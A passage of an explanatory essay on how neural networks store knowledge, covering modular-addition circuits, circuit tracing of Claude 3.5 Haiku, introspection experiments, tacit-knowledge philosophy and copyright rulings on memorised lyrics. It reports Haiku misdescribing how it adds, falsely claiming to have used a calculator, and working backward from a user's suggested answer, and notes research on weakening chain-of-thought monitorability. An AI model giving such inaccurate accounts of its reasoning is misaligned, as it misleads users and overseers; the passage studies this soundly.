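| Score from $k=2$ | 0.31 | -0.81 | 1 | -0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | -0.50 | -0.50 | 2 | -0.50 | -0.50 |

One wave is enough to pick out the 2, but its neighbours score fairly close to it. The second wave also peaks at 2 and cancels the neighbours' high scores. Adding it matters much more with 113 numbers, because a single wave gives the best wrong answer a score of about 0.998.

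### Checking the explanation

People can easily see a familiar pattern in a mass of numbers, so Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation in several ways. They found waves throughout the network, in both its weights and its activations. The weights that turn the MLP layer's activations into scores lie almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The part outside those directions is less than 0.55% of the size of the whole. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely follow a formula that uses a single frequency.

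Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. When the researchers kept only the part of the MLP layer's output outside the ten directions, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability.

Replacing the network's scores with a weighted sum of five cosines lowered the loss. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that a trained network's knowledge would compress into something a person can hold in mind. This network's knowledge does, though modular addition is about as regular as a task can be.

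In its first 1,400 passes through the training pairs, before it developed this procedure, the network memorised their answers and failed on other pairs. The waves took shape over the next 8,000 passes, while the score on new pairs hardly moved. Nanda and colleagues tracked this by deleting the five frequencies at each stage and measuring how much worse the network did on the training pairs. The deletions did more and more damage, so the network was coming to depend on the waves even for sums it had already memorised.

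The network suddenly began to answer new pairs correctly after about 10,000 passes, as training removed the memorised answers. The cause appears to be weight decay, a training setting that pushes weights towards zero, because the wave procedure needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do. Networks trained without weight decay or some similar pressure never switched to the wave procedure. For thousands of passes, anyone judging by test scores would have thought the network had learned nothing general, although much of the procedure was already in its weights.

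### The same sums by another route

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some used the procedure just described, which the paper calls the Clock. Others used one that nobody had described before, the Pizza.

The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all sum to 4, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line through 2 and 8. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line closest to the midpoint. The method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross.

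This weakness shows up in the formulas for the scores:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle. In one network, Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. That network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left and 91.4% with three, because each circle is weak on different sums and the others compensate.

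The choice of procedure depends partly on the architecture. The Clock has to multiply values from one number by values from the other, which attention can do. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it no longer responded to the input, the network learned the Pizza, which needs only absolute values. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one procedure to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas side by side, and some used no circles at all.

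Researchers disagree about how fundamental the difference is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents evidence that both kinds of network carry out one abstract procedure. In both, each group of hidden units responds to numbers at roughly even intervals, such as every fourth number, and the groups together narrow the answer down. That description seems fair at a general level, but predicting which sums will go wrong when part of a network fails requires knowing whether the network averages points or adds angles, and the training examples don't settle that.

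### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Nobody can yet read a commercial language model this completely. The best-known attempt to trace how one does addition examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to addition and other behaviours.

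Because one hidden unit often does several unrelated jobs, Ameisen and colleagues trained a substitute for the MLP layers, a relative of sparse autoencoders, with 30 million units that they call features. Training penalised activity, so only about 235 features are active at a typical token, and many of them have a meaning that a person can name. For one particular prompt, the researchers also hold the model's attention fixed. The influence of an earlier feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then a simple product,

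$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these links. A program discards the weak ones, and the researchers group and label what remains by hand.

Researchers found that the model computes 36 + 59 along parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another works with last digits, and leads from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "the sum ends in 5". A further path of medium precision helps with the size estimate. The model combines these results and gets 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. It doesn't need to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, as the school method does, because the size estimate already accounts for it.

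The step from "6 and 9" to "ends in 5" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs such entries because a unit responds whenever its inputs add up to more than a threshold. Suppose one unit responded to every pair that makes 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, those two pairs supply the same total input as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the unit would also have to respond to at least one of these wrong pairs. Features for particular pairs of digits avoid this problem, and a later feature can combine the features for all pairs whose sums end in 5.

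To check the map against the real model, the researchers reversed the signal of one group of features at a time. Reversing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path, left the size path mostly intact, and changed the answer to 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact figures.

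Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 and 9" feature active in text with no plus sign. One example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year next. The year was 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers swapped the feature for the one that handles 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Recalling "36 + 59" as a fact would not easily explain this.

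### What the tracing misses

For addition, the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot exactly when each feature was active. The plots showed that they had mislabelled some features when they had only ordinary text to go on. For example, they had thought the "6 and 9" feature detected any sum ending in 5. Most features have no such complete set of examples to check against.

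The substitute is also an imperfect copy. It reconstructs the MLP outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku with an error of 21.7%. On a smaller 18-layer model, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original for only half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy ones. When the researchers trace a particular prompt, they add correction terms that make the substitute match the original, but these terms are themselves unexplained.

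The method holds attention fixed, so it can't show why the model attends to one word and ignores another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The map shows that the model answered "B" because it had marked B as the correct option, but not how it picked 1945. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

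Interfering with the two paths changes the answer roughly as the map predicts, which is good evidence that the model uses them. There is much weaker evidence that nothing else contributes. Ameisen and colleagues mention a study by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who started from how language models represent numbers and found something consistent with the Clock. The features in the map may be another way of dividing up the same computation.

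### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers also traced how the model produced 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of carrying.

The researchers infer that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition as people do from the many worked sums in its training text. It learned to add through whatever changes to the weights improved its predictions. Ordinary training on text never compares what a model writes about its method with the activations that produced the answer, so there is no obvious reason for the two to match.

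The inference is plausible, but a single exchange is weak evidence for it. "How did you get that?" can also be a request for a method that justifies the answer, and a person who had done the sum by a mental shortcut might well reply with the school method. The model's account was also partly right, since it does combine 6 and 9. People misdescribe themselves too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments from the 1970s in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that had demonstrably not caused them. Similarly, Polanyi's cyclist stays upright despite having a mistaken idea of how.

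Other examples from Lindsey and colleagues show that an explanation can match the computation or depart from it badly. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out the steps for the square root of 0.64, they matched the tracing, which showed it computing the square root of 64. Asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one. In another version, the user suggested that the final answer to a longer problem was 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine.

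Written steps may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing out the steps.

### Can a model report its own state?

If a model's self-descriptions only imitated human text, changing its activations without changing the text shouldn't make those descriptions more accurate. Lindsey (2026) tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* with a technique called concept injection. To get a pattern for "all capitals", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capitals and subtracted its activations on a comparison text. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while it answered a question about whether it noticed an injected thought.

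Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes replied that it detected an injected thought, which seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It said so before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best layer and injection strength, and the other models that could do it succeeded less often. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. Even in successful cases, details such as the thought feeling "overly intense" may be invented.

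Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

- It is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes. A model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it to is accurate without meeting this condition.
- That dependence runs inside the model, and doesn't come from the model reading its own earlier output.
- The model first represents the fact that it is in the state. If someone stimulates it to say "love", the sentence "I am thinking about love" may be no more than the stimulated word coming out.

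The last condition is the hardest to test, and Lindsey has only indirect evidence for it.

The conditions also show why researchers disagree about simple cases. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) do not count a model's description of its "creative process" as introspection, but they accept as a minimal case a model that correctly infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choice is. If the model inferred the temperature from text it had just written, Lindsey's third condition would rule it out.

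Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a report can depend on internal states and still be false. The researchers put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked about it. The model said the word was an accident. When they also added a "bread" pattern to the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as its own choice and gave a reason for it. It was apparently using its earlier activations to judge what it had intended, so it claimed a word that the researchers had written.

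Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think it is premature to conclude that LLMs can introspect. They re-examined an experiment in which models predict labels derived from their own hidden states, and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did equally well, so the experiment hadn't shown that the models have any special access to themselves. They also found that models asked to detect tampering with their activations couldn't reliably tell it from odd changes to the input, so the models may only be noticing that something is unusual.

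A model couldn't identify the planted concept as shouting from a general sense of oddness alone. But the planted pattern also pushes the model towards words about shouting, and the two effects together could produce much the same reply. Lederman and Mahowald make a related argument in *Emergent introspection in AI is content-agnostic*, one of several follow-ups listed in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026).

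*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers contrary evidence. Its experiments alter a model's hidden states but leave the visible text unchanged, so the model can't detect the alteration from the text. The model's reports still change with its hidden states. The study also finds that, before answering, the model processes information about the alteration and regulates whether to express it.

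Results from experiments without tampering are also mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The results suggest that it had information that someone observing its behaviour from outside would lack. In another study, researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

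The strict version of the imitation story is therefore probably wrong, since changing only a model's activations can change what it says about itself, and the new self-report is sometimes correct. But this doesn't make the model's account of carrying the 1 accurate. Reporting one strong planted concept looks much easier than describing several paths that run at once, and Lindsey cites models' descriptions of how they calculate as an example of self-reports that can be inaccurate.

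## A network that names cities: does it have tacit knowledge?

So far "knowledge" has meant only information that a system uses to get things right, but philosophers usually require more. In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies set out conditions under which a neural network would count as knowing a rule that nobody wrote into it, and concluded that networks with distributed representations could not meet them. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that today's language models can meet them. The argument starts from an imaginary network that reads sentences such as "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" and can answer only "Paris" or "Berlin". It always names the right city.

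### Between a stored rule and a lucky match

A program could store the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" in a database and look it up to answer questions about the tower. That would be explicit knowledge, like PUFF's 55 rules for lung disease. The stored sentence helps cause the answer, and anyone with access to the database can read it.

Conformity is much weaker. A system conforms to a rule if its answers match the ones the rule prescribes, however it produces them. Budding gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers might fit a rule about pointy and floppy ears just as well as one about slit and round pupils, and the network might use neither. In a real case, an image classifier recognised horses reliably because every horse picture in its collection carried a watermark.

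Davies's notion of tacit knowledge lies between the two. He holds that a network has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule describes a structure inside the network that guides its behaviour but isn't itself written there. He set three constraints.

The constraint of *semantic description* is that the inputs and outputs must stand for something. Here the inputs are sentences about landmarks and the outputs are names of cities, and both have meanings by ordinary convention. Those meanings also give us the pattern to look for, since all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower's location concern one fact and those about the Brandenburg Gate's location concern another.

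The main constraint, *causal systematicity*, requires the same part of the mechanism to handle all inputs that share a meaning. Davies calls this part a "causal common factor". In the city network, one component would have to lead from every Eiffel Tower sentence to "Paris", and a different one from every Brandenburg Gate sentence to "Berlin". A network that had memorised each sentence separately would give the same answers but fail this constraint, because the answer to each sentence would have its own cause.

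*Syntactic structure* explains how a sentence reaches the right component. Davies uses the term for a physical property of the input's representation that determines what happens next, rather than for grammar. An example is a pattern of activation that is present whenever a sentence is about the Eiffel Tower.

### Many rules, one behaviour

The linguist Noam Chomsky explained human speech as a result of tacit knowledge of grammar. In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine objected that many sets of rules fit the same speech. If speakers can't state any of them, what makes it true that they follow one set and not another?

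The city network has the same problem. Suppose its sentences mention only the Eiffel Tower, the Sacré Coeur and the Brandenburg Gate. It might have a component for each landmark, it might have memorised every sentence, or it might answer "Berlin" whenever a sentence contains "Gate" and "Paris" otherwise. A sentence about the Reichstag could show whether it uses the last rule, but other rules would still fit the longer list of answers.

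Davies and the philosopher Gareth Evans replied that an experimenter can intervene inside the system, and Budding applies their reply to networks. The table shows what would happen if someone reversed the tower component in the landmark network, reversed the entry for the first sentence in the memorising network, or forced the detector on in the "Gate" network.

| Sentence | Before, in all three | Landmark network | Memorising network | "Gate" network |
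|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in" | Paris | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |
| "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" | Paris | Berlin | Paris | Berlin |
| "The Sacré Coeur is located in the city of" | Paris | Paris | Paris | Berlin |
| "The Brandenburg Gate is located in" | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |

Only the landmark network has tacit knowledge, in Davies's sense, of where the Eiffel Tower is. The "Gate" network arguably has tacit knowledge too, but of a rule about gates.

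This philosophical worry also applies to real networks. Some networks add using a procedure called the Clock and others using one called the Pizza. Both give the same sums, but researchers could tell them apart by looking inside the networks.

Intervention shows which components change which answers, but it doesn't settle everything Quine asked, because there may be several ways to word the rule those components follow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes a similar difficulty for theories of meaning, where different sets of axioms can yield the same theorems about sentences. If two wordings predict the same result for every possible intervention, nothing in the network favours either, though this matters little to an engineer who wants to change an answer.

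Lam (2022), in *Explanations in AI as Claims of Tacit Knowledge*, treats rules of this kind as a target for explainable AI. Some explainable AI methods are statistical. LIME, for example, varies an input and records how the output changes, to estimate which parts of the input mattered. Lam considers it more valuable to find interpretable components inside the system. Such an explanation amounts to a claim that the system has tacit knowledge of a rule, and the city table shows how that claim could be false even when every answer fits it.

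### The trouble with coffee

Davies doubted that networks could meet the constraint of syntactic structure. In a network with distributed representations, a word is a pattern across many units, and the pattern changes with context. The pattern for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If no pattern is common to all the sentences about coffee, nothing guarantees that the same component will handle them, and causal systematicity fails as well.

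Budding replies that the constraint is too strict. Language models turn words into vectors called embeddings, and words with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. Budding argues that similar inputs only need to land in the same region, because the network can then process them in the same way.

The key-value description of MLP layers suggests how closeness could do this. Suppose "coffee" is the vector $(0.9, 0.4)$ in one sentence and $(0.8, -0.3)$ in another, and a hidden unit has the key $(1, 0)$. The vectors' dot products with the key are 0.9 and 0.8, so the unit responds to both. The vectors differ, but they share a property that makes the unit respond, a large first entry, which is close to what Davies originally asked for.

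Sentences that use the same name are alike in an even simpler way, because a transformer gives a token the same starting vector in every sentence, apart from any information about its position. The surrounding words change that vector only in later layers. A sentence that refers to the Eiffel Tower without naming it, perhaps as the iron tower from the 1889 World's Fair, is a harder test because the model has to represent quite different words with nearby vectors.

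The drawback of a shared cause that depends on closeness is that it will tend to affect neighbouring facts too. If "tea" is $(0.7, 0.1)$, the coffee unit responds to it at 0.7. For the same reason, moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome in the toy memory layer also moved the Louvre, since their keys overlapped.

Budding cites the edits made by Meng and colleagues as evidence that real models have shared causes. The edits mostly carried over to rewordings and left similar subjects unchanged, as expected if they had reached a shared cause. Budding calls this evidence preliminary and points out that the edits did not score perfectly on either measure.

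The same edits show that the result of Davies's test depends on which sentences count as a group. An edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome but didn't mention the tower when prompted about Rome. It could therefore pass the test for questions that start from the tower and fail it for the larger set of questions whose answers depend on where the tower is.

### One cause or several?

Budding also acknowledges the difficulty that networks are often redundant. Hochman and colleagues have since found a second path to the answer for most facts, which leaves open whether there is still one common cause.

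Davies's constraint concerns whether different sentences share a cause, while the path experiments concern how many routes can lead to an answer. If the network can process every Eiffel Tower sentence by either of two routes, the sentences share both routes, and the network is still very unlike one that stores each sentence separately. That seems to satisfy Davies's constraint. But having two routes makes the simple intervention test unreliable, because blocking one may leave every answer unchanged, and a researcher might then wrongly conclude that the blocked route does nothing.

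It would be worse for Budding if one wording used the early route and another the late one. No single component would then handle all the sentences, and the network would be partway between sharing and memorising. Researchers could test this by running the path search on many wordings of one fact and comparing the layers. Hochman and colleagues could sometimes splice the two paths together, which already hints at sharing, because in those cases the paths must carry the information in compatible forms.

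Budding allows that a common factor might be spread over several layers. But the whole network is involved in every answer it gives, so if any collection of parts could count as a common factor, even the memorising network would pass. The other half of the requirement, that the factor must not take part in unrelated answers, prevents this. Trained networks meet that condition only roughly, because they use the same weights for many facts.

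Davies's notion therefore works better for language models as a matter of degree than as a yes-or-no test. The editing evidence suggests that a model can have a good deal of tacit knowledge, in his sense, about where a famous landmark is, and much less about what follows from its location.

### Does a shared cause amount to knowledge?

A coin-sorting machine seems to meet all three constraints. Coins stand for amounts of money by convention, one slot handles every coin of a given size, and a coin's diameter determines which slot it drops through. Few people would say the machine knows what coins are worth. If a machine can have the right internal causes without knowing anything, finding such causes in a language model can't show that the model knows where the Eiffel Tower is.

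The debate over Chomsky's theory raised the same doubt about people. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, equations from physics describe how a cyclist rounds a corner, but the cyclist doesn't need to know them. Rules of grammar might likewise describe how people speak without the speakers knowing the rules. Davies can reply that a common factor is a working part of the mechanism, not just a description of what the whole mechanism does. That distinguishes the network from a system that merely conforms to rules, but not from the coin sorter.

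What would be missing? The philosopher Stephen Stich listed some marks of ordinary knowledge. People who know something have usually thought of it at some time, will say it if asked (when they are being honest), and can understand a sentence that states it. Davies himself listed three ways in which tacitly known propositions differ from ordinary knowledge:

- their holder has no conscious access to them;
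- they involve concepts that the holder has only tacitly;
- the holder can't combine them freely with other things they know to draw conclusions.

Knowing the capital of France seems to require concepts of France and of a capital. Thornton (2022), in *Tacit knowledge*, similarly describes tacit knowledge as practical knowledge that is tied to a situation and structured by concepts. On that account, a causal structure without concepts wouldn't even be tacit knowledge.

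The city network plainly lacks Stich's marks, since it can only output one of two city names. A full language model is a less clear case. It will answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if someone asks, and it can respond sensibly when someone else says so. Judging by this behavior, its information about landmarks looks more like ordinary knowledge than most people's information about grammar does.

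The best evidence against calling it belief is that a changed fact connects poorly with the model's other information. After Davidson and colleagues retrained models to change a fact, the models often confirmed both the old answer and the new one. A person who came to believe the new answer would normally give up the old one. But the researchers changed these facts artificially, and a fact that appears in many different training texts may connect better with a model's other information, so such experiments could make models look more fragmented than they usually are.

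Thomas Nagel suggested testing for unconscious knowledge of a rule by showing people the rule and seeing whether they recognise it "from the inside" as the one they had been following, without inferring this from their own behaviour. Stich doubted that speakers could do this with the technical rules linguists write. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of how it adds gives little reason to expect that it would do better with its own procedure. If a model agreed with whatever rule it was shown, its agreement would not be evidence of recognition.

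Budding sets aside whether Davies's tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense. That is reasonable when the aim is to predict or change a model's answers, because only their causes matter for that. But whether a model lied about where the tower is depends on whether it believed something other than what it said, and we can't tell that from Davies's constraints.

### Knowledge that belongs to a group

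So far we have looked for knowledge inside one system. Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, thinks some of the most important tacit knowledge belongs to groups. He distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge, which *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) discusses alongside other theories.

| Kind | Why it is tacit | Example | Can it become explicit? |
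|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Nobody has happened to put it into words, or to pass it on | How to mount a part in a new laser | Yes |
| Somatic | It belongs to skilled use of the body | Riding a bicycle | Yes, in the sense that a machine can reproduce it |
| Collective | It belongs to a society or group | Judging which papers to take seriously | Not in the foreseeable future |

The laser in the table is the TEA laser, an early design that many scientists failed to build on their first attempts. A builder working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long and had too much inductance for the laser to work. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept the wire short. They didn't need to understand why this worked. The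 explanation later appeared in print, so a model trained on today's texts could learn it.

Collective tacit knowledge is harder to get from texts. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) describe how Collins sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. Its author was a physics professor, and one respondent called the work professionally done, but the physicists chose not to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the same people kept citing one another, and the style was typical of papers that reject relativity.

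A program could count citations, but someone would have to decide how many are too many, and the answer varies. Physicists have listened to a respected colleague's wild idea. They learn to make such judgements through years of training and conversation in small groups. Collins and Thorne argue that language models have no access to that training and conversation. A model may reach the same verdict from written text, but only by imitating judgements that people have already made.

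To show this dependence on writing, Collins and Thorne altered the Monty Hall problem. In the original game, one of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. The contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to show a goat. Switching to box B raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. Collins and Thorne tried it on 20 language models in April 2025, and every model's answer was to switch. Of the 14 people who replied, they excluded four, and the other ten all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat for its milk and meat.

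The contrast is striking, but the test is small and the exclusions matter. Two of the four discarded replies said only yes or no, and at least one of those people may have reasoned as the models did. The models also weren't exactly wrong, since the usual aim of the game is to win the car.

Collins and Thorne expected that models would soon handle the new puzzle because people would write about it, as had apparently happened with an earlier variant in which the boxes had glass doors. But their explanation then fits either outcome, because they can attribute a success to somebody having written the answer down and a failure to nobody having done so. A fairer test would use a steady supply of new, unpublished puzzles.

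They also claim that language models fail on questions beyond what people have written about. By late 2026 that was too strong. Chuma and colleagues describe how researchers used an AI model in July 2026 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an open problem in mathematics. They also describe AlphaProof Nexus, a system that pairs language models with a proof checker and proved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models couldn't have copied these answers from existing papers.

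Collins and Thorne do allow that machines could contribute in fields where everyone agrees on the rules and procedures, and mathematics with a proof checker comes close to that. Some of what followed the AI results also supports their view. Chuma and colleagues report the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that problems solved with AI often lead to fewer seminars, collaborations and newcomers, partly because the people who prompted the model can't answer questions about the result. A correct proof evidently doesn't give a group the shared understanding it needs to teach the proof and build on it.

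This doesn't contradict Budding. A model could have what Davies calls tacit knowledge of where a landmark is, a fact people wrote down long ago, and still lack a physics community's judgment of what deserves attention. Collins and Thorne don't rule out that a model could acquire that judgment. A model that can follow speech might one day sit in on physicists' conversations. It would still lack the general training in physics that comes before them, but Collins and Thorne note that Collins lacked it too.

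### Could anyone write it all down?

Budding separates two senses in which a network's knowledge can be tacit. People may need special tools to find and describe the structure, or the structure may have no meaningful description even in principle. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues for something close to the second, at least for the abilities that make language models worth having. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

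1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model. There would then be a set of human-readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input.
2. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
3. History has shown that expert systems are weaker than language models.
4. The rules therefore can't cover everything the model does, and what they leave out is the valuable part.

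The weak step in the argument is generalizing from the expert systems that people built to all possible sets of rules. The history of expert systems shows that interviews with specialists produce too few rules, but it doesn't rule out that other readable rules could match a language model, including rules that researchers might one day extract from the model itself.

Cheng has another argument, which doesn't rely on this history. In an ancient Chinese parable, Cook Ding carves an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has already used, and so on back to the wrist. Every variable depends continuously on the others. Words and rules come in separate pieces, so Cheng concludes that they can't capture such a skill, however many there are. Cheng disagrees with Collins about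 cycling for the same reason. Collins thinks that physics can explain how to balance, but that people can't calculate fast enough to use the explanation while riding. Cheng thinks the obstacle is the structure of the skill, which faster calculation wouldn't overcome.

But mathematics often describes continuous, interdependent quantities. For example, a few trigonometric formulas capture the wave procedure for addition that Nanda and colleagues found. Cheng counts mathematical formulas among the human tools that come in separate pieces, so this is a counterexample to the claim that such tools can't capture a continuous procedure.

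A language model is also a digital object, so its weights and program already describe it completely in separate symbols, but people lack a description short and clear enough to understand. At least for networks, then, the problem is one of quantity, which is the explanation Cheng rejects.

A more modest version of Cheng's view is much harder to dismiss. The learned procedures that researchers have written out most completely are for simple, regular tasks, such as adding numbers on a clock face, which nobody needs a language model to do. The abilities that people value most are less regular, and Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about compression still apply to them. Cheng also cites a 2025 theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong for some inputs. The theorem rules out a short and perfect account of everything a model does, but still allows accurate accounts of particular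 abilities, or a long account that people use a piece at a time.

Cheng accepts that interpretability research can provide local understanding and reduce dangerous blind spots. The practical advice is to limit what a system can do, for example by restricting its permissions, rather than rely on training to make it trustworthy.

Recent evidence also suggests that more of a human skill can be written down than the people who have it can state. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes experiments in mathematics tutoring. Language models analysed conversations by expert tutors and described the knowledge behind them. These descriptions improved the quality of tutoring responses more than the experts' own accounts did. Novices who trained on them also came significantly closer to the experts' level, though a gap remained. That gap may include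 something like Cook Ding's skill, which no description can convey, or the novices may only have needed more practice.

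## Song lyrics and photographs in court: is a work stored in the weights?

A song lyric differs from most of what a network learns because it existed as an exact text before training. A model that can recite the lyric must have kept something of that particular text, beyond what it learned about songs in general. Researchers call this memorisation, meaning that a model retains particular training material closely enough for someone to extract it.

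Authors and publishers have rights over who may copy their work, so judges have had to decide whether a memorised work is a copy. Courts ruled on three such cases within nine months, two in Munich and one in London. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, brought both Munich cases. In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

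| | GEMA v OpenAI | GEMA v Suno | Getty Images v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Munich Regional Court I, 11 November 2025 | Munich Regional Court I, 31 July 2026 | High Court, London, 4 November 2025 |
| Works | Nine German song lyrics | The music of six songs | Photographs and other images |
| Claimant's account of the weights | They contain the lyrics | They contain the songs, complete and unaltered | They contain no copies, but making them involved copying |
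| Developer's account of the weights | Patterns learned from all the training text | Learned patterns and generalised features | Learned patterns, with no copy present at any time |
| Decision | The weights contain copies | The weights contain copies | The weights do not contain copies and never did |
| Status | OpenAI has appealed | Suno has announced an appeal | Getty has permission to appeal |

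### Asking for the chorus

The OpenAI case concerned the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos", a recent hit, and "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei", a children's Christmas song. All nine were in the training data. The Munich court's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), describes how GEMA's lawyers got ChatGPT to reproduce them. They asked plain questions, such as what a song's lyrics or chorus were, or how the first verse went. Some tests used GPT-4 and others used custom chatbots built on GPT-4o. The lawyers switched off web search in the custom chatbots, so the words could not have come from a web page. ChatGPT produced the lyrics with some changes.

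The lawyers had also told each custom chatbot that it was an expert who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them in full. This instruction may have made the model more likely to recite lyrics, but it didn't contain any of them.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), OpenAI argued in its defence that its models don't store or copy particular training data, and that their parameters reflect what they learned from the whole training set. It also argued that users are responsible for the outputs because they write the prompts.

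The judges left open how memorisation works in detail, so they didn't need to reject OpenAI's description of the weights. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics, which were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and that was enough to show that the model contained them. German law also requires that a copy have a physical form and that people be able to perceive the work, at least indirectly. The parameters gave the lyrics a physical form, and the chatbot let people read them.

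According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*, the court drew an analogy with MP3 files. MP3 compression discards parts of a recording that listeners barely notice and encodes the rest as numbers. Playing the file doesn't exactly reproduce the original recording, yet people accept that the file contains a copy of the song. The law firm CMS reports that the court also considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values distributed over many parameters.

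The analogy is imperfect because an MP3 file is designed to preserve a recording and usually holds one song, while GPT-4's training wasn't designed to preserve a Christmas song and its weights also serve everything else the model does. The analogy still shows that an inexact, encoded version of a work can be a copy. The evidence that these weights held these lyrics came from the model's outputs.

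### What the prompt supplies

An output is evidence about the weights only to the extent that the prompt didn't supply the work. A three-word title doesn't specify the next 300 words of a lyric, so a model that reproduces them in order must have learned them in training. If a user pasted in half the lyric and asked for the rest, the output would be evidence about the second half only. The Munich court made a similar distinction when it decided who was responsible for the outputs. The court held that a developer can lose control over an output that a user provokes, but that the prompts in this case were too simple to have provoked the lyrics.

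Prompts were a harder issue in the Suno case. GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno's song generator the full original lyrics of each song, along with the title and a musical style, such as "Disco, late 70s" for "Rasputin". The words therefore came from the prompt, and GEMA sued only over the music. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the prompts gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement.

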